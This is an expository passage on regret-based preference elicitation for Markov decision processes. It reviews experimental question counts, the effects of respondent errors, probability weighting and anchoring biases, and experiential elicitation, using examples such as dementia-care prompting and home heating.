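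Except at the very beginning, minimax regret with the current-solution strategy produced policies with better worst-case values than maximin did, even though maximin optimizes worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier found this somewhat surprising and attribute it to the regret-based questions being more informative. For any given set of answers, no policy can have a higher worst-case value than the maximin policy. But the two programs asked different questions, and the answers the regret-based program received removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

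### Two servers sharing resources

The same paper includes a less artificial test, in which two application servers share three units of computing resource. Demand on each server moves randomly among three levels, and the system can reallocate the units at every step. The reward is the sum of the two servers' utilities minus a penalty for taking units away from a server. Regan and Boutilier assumed that a server's utility never falls as its resources or demand increase.

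Max regret and true regret both fell to almost zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four of the problem's 900 rewards. On average, the program asked about 106.5 different state-action pairs, or 12% of the total. When it used maximin instead, its questions covered just over 68%, probably because maximin never compares a policy with the best alternative and so can't show that an uncertain reward no longer affects the choice.

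The max regret figures come from the faster approximation and may be too low. But the policies were almost certainly good, because true regret doesn't depend on the approximation and also fell to almost zero.

Each server can have zero to three units and three levels of demand, so it has 12 utilities. The 900 rewards are therefore built from only 24 utilities and the costs of moving resources. Two hundred questions is about eight per utility, compared with 0.22 per reward. A program that asked about the utilities directly might need far fewer questions, since one answer would affect every state in which the server has the same resources and demand.

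Regan and Boutilier designed the methods in their 2011 paper on additive rewards to exploit this kind of structure, and tested them on the server problem and in assistive technology.

### Prompting a person with dementia

Regan and Boutilier tested the dementia-care model in their other 2011 paper, on updating the list of candidate policies during elicitation. At each moment of the 14-step task, the system can do nothing, give one of five increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver. More intrusive prompts are more likely to get the person to the next step, but every prompt becomes less effective as the delay grows or if an earlier prompt has failed.

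In real use, a caregiver would have to supply the model's 12 reward parameters. In the experiment, the researchers instead generated random starting bounds for them, in much the same way as for their random MDPs. So the preferences aren't those of any actual caregiver, although the model of how people respond to prompts is fairly realistic.

The experiment compared a fixed list of policies with a list of about the same size that the program updated while waiting for each answer.

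| | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions until the regret bound is 20% of its starting value | Almost 35 | About 12 |
| Final result | Stalls at roughly 18% after about 40 questions | Finds the optimal policy after about 60 questions |

With the updated list, the first 12 questions, one per parameter, reduced the bound by 80%. Eliminating the remaining 20% took about 48 more questions. As in the random MDPs, an analyst who can accept a small possible loss needs far fewer questions than one who wants a proof of optimality.

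The stall at 18% came from policies missing from the fixed list, not from the answers. The recommended policy may have been much better than the program could prove.

This result depends on the computers of the time, because the time limit for calculating regret determined the length of the list. A faster machine could search a longer list, so with a fixed list the error would probably level off at a lower value. Faster hardware would have less effect on the figure of 60 questions, because updating the list had already brought the error close to zero.

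### Questions per parameter

Dividing the number of questions by the number of parameters gives very different figures for the four problems.

| Problem | Parameters | Questions | Regret reached | Questions per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 378 | Under 40 | 0.05, down from 0.30 | About 0.1 |
| Random MDPs | 50 | Under 100 | Zero | Under 2 |
| Two servers | 900 | 200 | Almost zero | 0.22 |
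| Dementia prompting | 12 | About 12 | 20% of the starting bound | 1 |
| Dementia prompting | 12 | About 60 | Zero | 5 |

The total number of questions varies much less than the number of parameters. The server problem has 75 times as many parameters as the dementia model, but it took only about three times as many questions to bring regret to zero or close to it. Most parameters in a large model don't affect the choice between good options, and the current-solution strategy skips them. The dementia model has only 12 parameters, and few of them can be skipped. For example, the cost of a particular prompt matters in every state where the system might use it.

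The number of questions per parameter is therefore a poor guide to how hard a new problem will be. It also depends on how the analyst writes the model, as the server problem shows. The total number of questions is more useful. For these problems it ranges from about a dozen for a rough answer to 200 for an almost optimal one, though the totals aren't strictly comparable.

The experiments began with different amounts of knowledge. In the prompting example, before the relative answered any questions, each option could lose as much as 1, the whole length of the scale. The relative had to give at least eight answers to produce the bounds that reduced minimax regret to 0.25. A simulation that started from those bounds would not count those answers. All the experiments here started from random bounds, and real respondents would have to supply such bounds unless the analyst could get them elsewhere.

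The regret scales differ too. The dementia results are percentages of the starting bound, which depends on the starting intervals. In the MDPs, losses build up over many steps, while renting a car is a single choice. Anchor utilities in the car-rental test could be in the tens, so a regret of 0.30 must have been rescaled, but the experiment's description doesn't explain how. The same percentage of starting regret could be a trivial loss in one problem and a serious one in another, so the 17% left after the car-rental drop from 0.30 to 0.05 isn't necessarily comparable to the 20% left in the dementia model.

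The questions also differ in scope. Most of the car-rental questions could be about a single factor. In the server problem, each question covers a complete step, including both servers' demand, their current resources and the new allocation. The dementia questions also cover complete steps, but the reward for a step is the sum of several of the 12 parameters, so one answer can limit several unknowns at once. Answering 12 questions of that kind may take more effort than answering 12 questions about single factors in the car-rental problem.

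Even the current-solution strategy varied. In the dementia test, Regan and Boutilier weighted each gap by the recommended policy's visitation frequency but not the witness's. This version scores any reward that only the witness collects as zero, even if that reward is the main source of regret.

The car-rental and random-MDP figures are averages over 20 random cases, so even where the average is below 100 questions, some users may need many more. The random draws may also differ from real preferences. People's values for different levels of an attribute usually follow a pattern, such as less delay being better, and a program that knows the pattern can rule out many reward functions without asking. But real options may be closer in value than random ones, and proving which is best would then take more questions.

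### Later tests

In 2013, Weng and Zanuttini proved an upper limit on the number of questions for a related method, whereas the Toronto experiments provide no such limit. Before their program finds an optimal policy, the tutor has to make a number of comparisons that is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. This rules out exponential growth, but the number could still be far more than a person would answer. They also tested the method on other problems and report that it was efficient in practice.

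*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) adapts the current-solution strategy to a program that has a probability distribution over the person's preferences. For each pair of solutions, it calculates the expected loss from recommending one instead of the other, whereas the original strategy uses the largest possible loss. It then recommends the solution whose largest expected loss is smallest. The strategy for picking questions can therefore be used without the strict worst-case view it came from. However, question counts from this version can't be used to confirm the earlier counts, because it stops on a different kind of evidence.

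*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) checks the comparison with maximin more closely by testing both criteria on randomly generated data. Its tests of questions chosen one at a time used 50 simulated users, with smaller cases for regret than for worst-case utility because regret was harder to compute. Questions chosen to minimize regret led to lower worst-case regret, as in the 2009 results. But questions chosen to maximize worst-case utility led to higher worst-case utility, whereas in Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs the regret-based program had done better on both measures. The advantage of regret-based questions for reducing regret has thus held up in a different setting, but their advantage on worst-case value may be specific to MDPs or to how the 2009 maximin program chose its questions.

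## How well people can answer, and what a wrong answer does

The simulated users in those tests never made a mistake. A real person sometimes misreads a question, forgets which attributes stay fixed, or has no firm opinion and guesses. The program stores each answer as a hard constraint, so one wrong answer removes the person's true reward function from the feasible set, and later correct answers can't restore it. If each answer is independently wrong 5% of the time, the probability that the true function is still in the set after 40 answers is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. After 60 answers, roughly the number needed to find the optimal policy in the dementia model, it is about 0.05.

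The reported max regret does not show when an answer is wrong. Suppose the program has the correct values for the relative's constants, λ_D = 0.2 and λ_P = 0.3, and for v_D, which is 0.6, and has placed v_P between 0.3 and 0.8. The true v_P is 0.75, so prompting is worth 0.845 and waiting 0.8. The relative is asked whether v_P is at least 0.55 and mistakenly says no. For every remaining value of v_P, waiting is better than prompting by at least 0.015. The program therefore recommends waiting and reports a max regret of zero, but the relative loses 0.045 by waiting.

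Further questions wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake. If the program kept bisecting, it would ask about 0.425, 0.4875 and 0.519. The relative would correctly say yes each time, and the interval would close in on 0.55 from below. The only sign of the mistake would be the run of identical answers. If the true value were equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, six yeses in a row would happen 1 time in 64, so a run like that is a good reason to ask about 0.55 again.

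A constant error rate is a crude assumption, because people are more likely to slip when the two options are nearly equal. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, consider both a constant rate and a logit model. For a bound query, the logit model gives

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−(v − p)/τ)),

where τ sets how quickly answers become reliable as p moves away from the true value v. With τ = 0.05, the chance of a wrong answer is under 1% at a distance of 0.25, 12% at 0.1 and 38% at 0.025. Bisection heads straight for the hard questions. For someone whose v_P is 0.6, the chance of answering the first two midpoint questions correctly is 84%, but the chance of answering all seven correctly is only 5%. Most of these errors do little harm, since a wrong answer at 0.59 misplaces the value by only about 0.01. The dangerous errors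 are blunders far from the indifference point, like the one in the example.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to leave some slack around the query point. After a yes, the program records v ≥ p − ε instead of v ≥ p, and after a no it records v ≤ p + ε. The guarantee holds as long as every wrong answer is within ε of the truth. But a midpoint question now reduces a gap of w to w/2 + ε, so the gap never shrinks below 2ε. With ε = 0.05, the gap goes from 1 to 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, and approaches 0.1. In an MDP with a discount factor of 0.95, gaps of 0.1 on every reward could still allow a loss of 2 on a scale where policy values reach 20. Slack also doesn't protect against larger errors. In the example, it would move the false upper bound from 0.55 to 0.6, and waiting would still seem to have zero regret.

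Repeating questions helps with blunders if the blunders are independent. If the program asks each question until two answers agree, a 5% error rate falls to about 0.7%, and the probability that the true function is not ruled out after 40 questions is about 0.75. This takes about 84 answers instead of 40. However, people may remember their earlier answer, and someone who has misunderstood the question will be wrong every time. Repetition is also tiresome. In user studies of elicitation interfaces, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues found that people don't want to spend extra effort where it seems unnecessary.

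Another option is to drop answers when they contradict each other. Suppose the relative has said that λ_D is at least λ_P, that λ_P is at least 0.3, and that λ_D is below 0.25. No utility function satisfies all three, so the feasible set is empty and at least one answer must be wrong. Removing any one of them makes the feasible set nonempty again, but the answers don't show which one to remove. If the program guesses, its guarantee depends on the guess. Bisecting a single unknown never produces a contradiction, because each question tests a value inside the current interval. To detect contradictions, an analyst has to include some questions whose answers are already implied by earlier ones.

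A more cautious version allows for an error before any contradiction appears. The program calculates max regret over every utility function that violates at most one answer, so the guarantee holds even if any one answer is wrong. With 40 answers and a 5% error rate, though, the chance of at most one error is only 40%. Allowing for two errors raises this to 68%, but the program then has to consider 780 pairs of answers to leave out. The person also has to answer more questions, because a bound counts only once enough answers support it.

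The last repair replaces hard constraints with probabilities. Suppose a Bayesian program assumes a 5% error rate and starts with a 50% probability that v_P is at least 0.55. After the mistaken no, that probability falls to 5%. If the program asks again and the relative says yes, the probability returns to 50%, and another yes raises it to 95%. The program can recover because no value ever becomes impossible. For the same reason, max regret over all the possible functions never falls, so the analyst has to use an expected loss, or a worst case over a region that has, say, 95% of the probability. Both depend on the prior and the assumed error rate. If the relative actually errs 20% of the time, the same three answers justify a probability of only 80%.

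### Tests with people

Random mistakes are only part of the problem, and finding the rest requires real respondents. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their method on 40 users in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (2010). UTPREF uses the method to help students find rental accommodation, with a utility function that has overlapping factors. The study examined whether the system found good apartments, whether users understood and accepted minimax regret, and whether questions with a precise meaning in the model gave more accurate results than simple ones.

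The regret criterion led to good recommendations and made sense to the users. Simple questions with an ambiguous meaning worked about as well as the valid but more demanding ones. Leaving out the interacting attributes may matter little in practice if the interactions are weak or if people fill in sensible levels for themselves. This gives an analyst with impatient respondents some reason to use the simpler questions, but the evidence comes from only 40 users and one kind of product, apartments, which are much easier to picture than a minute of dementia care.

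*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes a trial in which online workers stated preferences about how hospitals should prioritize COVID-19 patients. The trial compared questions chosen by a robust algorithm with random questions. Some groups of workers gave the same preferences, but most workers differed, even though the sample lacked demographic diversity. The paper concludes that no single policy would suit everyone, which is the basic reason to ask individuals for their preferences.

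But some of that variety could be noise. If two people have identical preferences and each errs 5% of the time, they agree on a given question with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and on all of ten questions only 37% of the time. Asking some people the same questions again a week later would help separate real differences from errors.

### How people weigh probabilities

People's answers to standard gambles can be inconsistent in a way that repetition can't fix. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. With utilities of 0 for nothing and 1 for $4,000, the first choice means u($3,000) is above 0.8. The second means 0.25 × u($3,000) is below 0.2, so u($3,000) is below 0.8, and no utility function fits both choices. This pattern, called the certainty effect, has appeared in many experiments, including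 some without money.

Cumulative prospect theory explains it by replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, use a standard form of this function,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

It underweights large probabilities, with w(0.5) = 0.42 and w(0.8) = 0.61, and overweights small ones, with w(0.1) = 0.19. An outcome that is certain keeps its full weight of 1. With these weights, anyone whose utility for $3,000 is between 0.61 and 0.90 makes both of the choices above.

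In a bound query, the person compares the sure outcome's value v with w(p), but the program treats the answer as a comparison with p. The two options seem equal to the person when w(p) = v, and the program records that p as the value.

| True value | Value the program records |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 |

Suppose the relative has these weights and a true v_P of 0.6. The relative correctly answers yes at p = 0.5. At 0.75 the gamble feels like a 57% chance, so the relative says yes again, which rules out the true value after only two questions. The next answers are no at 0.875, no at 0.8125 and yes at 0.781. These answers are consistent with one another and close in on 0.79.

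This can easily lead to a bad decision. Suppose someone is choosing between a 95% chance of $2,700 and an 85% chance of $3,500. Their true utility is 0.8 for $2,700 and 1 for $3,500, but standard gambles give 0.95 for $2,700. The program values the first option at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the second at 0.85, so it recommends the first. The first option's true expected utility is only 0.76, so choosing it loses 0.09 in expected utility, which the program doesn't report.

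Hines and Larson ran simulations with these two probabilities, varying the amounts of money. In each run, they used Wang and Boutilier's procedure until minimax regret was at most 0.01, then evaluated the recommendation with the simulated user's real utilities and weights. The actual regret stayed within the supposed maximum in 68.5% of runs. It exceeded the maximum by up to 0.1 in 19% of runs, by 0.1 to 0.15 in 8.5%, and by more than 0.15 in 4%. They had picked probabilities near 1 because the two theories differ most there, so regret probably exceeds the maximum less often in ordinary problems.

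*A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* also searches for cases where the actual regret exceeds the reported figure. Each test paired two gambles. One gave the best outcome with probability p and a middling outcome otherwise, and the other gave a different middling outcome with probability p′ and the worst outcome otherwise. For 44% of the pairs, some combination of utilities and realistic weights produced such a case. The largest excess was 0.215 for weighting curves within one standard deviation of the average, and 0.444 for curves within three.

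These figures count pairs of gambles for which a failure is possible, so they don't mean that 44% of people would get a bad recommendation. The sizes of the errors are also doubtful, because the calculation takes the recorded utility to be w(u), whereas the thesis's formula for the value of a gamble implies the inverse of w, as in the table above. Standard gambles conflict with prospect theory either way.

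According to the thesis, the average weighting curve above explains only about 39% of the variation in people's departures from neutral weighting, so an analyst can't rely on it to correct every answer. People also distort probabilities more in medical questions than in questions about money, so an analyst can't measure someone's curve on small bets and apply it to medical decisions.

### Questions that cancel the weights

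The thesis and the 2010 paper propose an alternative that never needs the whole curve. It needs only the probability p* at which

w(p*)/w(1 − p*) = 1/2.

For someone who takes probabilities at face value, p* is 1/3. With the curve above, it is about 0.24. Once the program knows p*, it picks two outcomes s and t with known utilities and asks the person to name a third outcome, v. The person should be indifferent between getting t with probability p* (otherwise s) and getting v with probability 1 − p* (otherwise s). Under prospect theory, this means

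w(1 − p*)[u(v) − u(s)] = w(p*)[u(t) − u(s)].

Dividing by w(1 − p*) cancels the weights and leaves u(v) − u(s) = ½[u(t) − u(s)], so v is exactly halfway between s and t in utility. For instance, Hines and Larson's simulated user would find a 24% chance of $3,500 as good as a 76% chance of about $1,590, so $1,590 has a utility of 0.5. The program can then use $1,590 in later questions.

To find p*, the program first needs an outcome z worth twice as much as the best outcome in the problem. In the thesis's example, the outcomes run from $0 to $10, and the user names a probability that makes two gambles equally good. The first gives $40 with that probability and $0 otherwise. The second gives $20 with that probability and $10 otherwise. If the user answers 0.6, a 40% chance of getting $10 instead of $0 is worth as much to them as a 60% chance of getting $40 instead of $20.

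The program then replaces $0 with $10 in the first gamble and asks what amount z should replace $10 in the second. The $40-to-$20 difference and its probability are unchanged, so the step from $10 to z must be worth as much as the step from $0 to $10. If $10 has utility 1, z has utility 2. The program then compares z with probability p against $10 with probability 1 − p, with nothing otherwise, and narrows p by bisection until it reaches p*. In the simulations, the program asked an average of 14 preparatory questions before the first one that could reduce regret.

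After that, the questions reduced regret faster than standard gambles did, even for simulated users who followed expected utility. But each question asks for an exact amount of money, and that answer provides much more information than a yes or no, so comparing the number of questions isn't a fair comparison of effort. Naming exact amounts is also the kind of judgement that bound queries were meant to avoid. Hines and Larson acknowledge that people may not be able to answer the preparatory comparisons accurately enough.

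The outcomes also have to lie on a continuous scale with no upper limit. Money meets this requirement much better than verbal prompts do. The relative can't name an intrusion halfway between a prompt and a call to the caregiver, or one twice as good as no intrusion. Comparisons between sure outcomes are more practical for problems like that.

### Attribute ranges, splits and suggested numbers

People also misjudge scaling constants. A constant should rise when the attribute's range widens, but in studies of attribute weights, including experiments by Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber, people adjusted their weights too little. Someone who calls delay "fairly important" when the worst delay is ten minutes tends to say the same when it is an hour. An anchor bound query gives some protection because its outcomes include both ends of the range, though the person can still skim over them.

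Splitting an attribute into parts also tends to increase the total weight people give it, as Weber and other colleagues found. The car buyer gave 100 points to the engine, 60 to the body and 40 to the colour. If the analyst splits colour into paint and upholstery, the two should share the 40 points. If the buyer gives them 30 each instead, colour's share rises from 20% to 27% (60 of 220 points), even though the cars are the same. To check for this, the analyst can ask about the attribute both whole and in parts. In an additive model, the constants for the parts must add up to the constant for the whole.

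Answers may also be biased toward a number the person has just seen. This is called the anchoring effect, and it is unrelated to the method's anchor outcomes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

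Every bound query with a gamble displays a number, so midpoint questions could plausibly have this effect. A pull towards p can't by itself reverse the answer about p. If the relative's v_P is 0.6 and a question about 0.5 makes it feel like 0.55, the answer is still yes. But the pull can cause wrong answers to later questions. If it persists, the relative correctly says no at 0.75 and 0.625, then wrongly says no at 0.5625. The program ends up with an interval from 0.5 to 0.5625, which excludes the true value.

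Bisection always starts in the middle, so a persistent pull towards the starting point would move everyone's values towards the centre of the scale. An analyst could test for this by starting half the respondents at 0.25 and the other half at 0.75, then comparing the final intervals. Sun and colleagues studied anchoring bias in value functions, which people state without gambles, so their work doesn't directly show whether the bias affects answers to yes-or-no gambles.

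### Comparing sequences of rewards

Weng and Zanuttini's interactive value iteration uses sequences instead of gambles. The program starts with only the order of the possible rewards, r₁ < r₂ < … < r_k, and sets the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. It then plans as usual, finding the best action in each state over longer and longer horizons. Because the values of the other rewards are unknown, it records the value of an action as a list of how many times each reward is likely to occur, with later rewards discounted.

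To compare two actions, the program first checks whether one action's list of rewards is better whatever the rewards are worth, which is true if it has at least as many rewards at or above every level. If that fails, a linear program checks whether the tutor's earlier answers determine which list is better. The program asks the tutor only if both checks fail. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* gives an example with three rewards, in which the tutor has to say whether getting r₁ and r₃ is as good as getting r₂ twice.

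With r₁ = 0 and r₃ = 1, a yes means that r₂ is at most 0.5. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst steps gives the same bound, but this question doesn't mention a probability. In the machine example, the owner could compare two gentle steps with one hard step and one step on a worn machine, and the answer would determine the policy. Other bounds work the same way. To ask whether v_P is at least 0.8, the analyst can compare five minutes with a verbal prompt against four minutes with no intrusion and one with the caregiver present.

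Sequences avoid probability weighting, but a bound at 0.59 would take a sequence of 100 steps. The lists that planning produces also usually contain fractions, such as 2.5 hard steps and 2.5 worn ones, which are hard to describe. And the arithmetic is valid only if the person values each step separately, so it would fail for someone who minds a caregiver's visit much more at the end of a bad afternoon.

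The follow-up paper describes bound queries as potentially hard to answer and comparisons as much less demanding. The original procedure was not explicitly designed to limit the number of questions, and the paper suggests several improvements. One is to wait until all the actions in a state can be considered together. If a third action is better than the other two, there is no need to know which of those two is better. Another is to start with the question that would settle the most other comparisons, even if the answer is the less helpful one. A third is to ignore small possible differences in the early rounds and tighten the standard later. In the paper's experiments, these changes greatly reduced the number of questions.

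Asking fewer questions leaves fewer chances for error, but it doesn't make the method more tolerant of mistakes. Each answer still becomes a hard constraint, and a wrong one can affect every later comparison.

### Asking about what someone has just experienced

People may answer more accurately when they have recently experienced the situation in question. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, model this by making both the effort of answering and the noise in the answer depend on the states the user has been in. They give the example of home buyers, who visit ten homes on average. Of these buyers, 80% know whether a home is right as soon as they step inside, while a written description would be much harder to judge.

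Their application is a system that adjusts a home's temperature as electricity prices change. It asks users how much they would have to save to accept a temperature one degree higher for an hour in the current conditions. The answer is still a number, but it puts a price on something the user can feel at that moment. An analyst could turn the question into a bound query by naming a saving and asking whether it would be enough.

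Regan and Boutilier's program can ask about states it hasn't visited, but it loses that advantage if users need recent experience of a situation to answer well, because the system may then have to bring the situation about before asking about it. Perrault and Boutilier show how much this can matter with an example in which only one of many states gives a reward and the user can identify it only from a special state. Suppose there are 100 candidate states, the reward is 10 per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and moving to the special state carries a penalty of 5. By their formulas, a system that never asks earns a total reward of about 1, while one that goes to the special state and asks earns about 77.

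The system models the user's preferences with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty at each point. In tests that combined real and synthetic data, it earned more reward than several simpler approaches. It is designed for high average reward under a prior, so it doesn't offer the worst-case guarantee of minimax regret.

For the prompting system, the same idea would mean asking the relative about a verbal prompt shortly after it happens. The relative would no longer have to imagine the episode, but one unusually bad afternoon could skew the answer. The system also should not arrange every outcome it asks about. Trying a slightly warmer room is harmless, but nobody should leave a person with dementia struggling at a sink to find out how much the delay matters.
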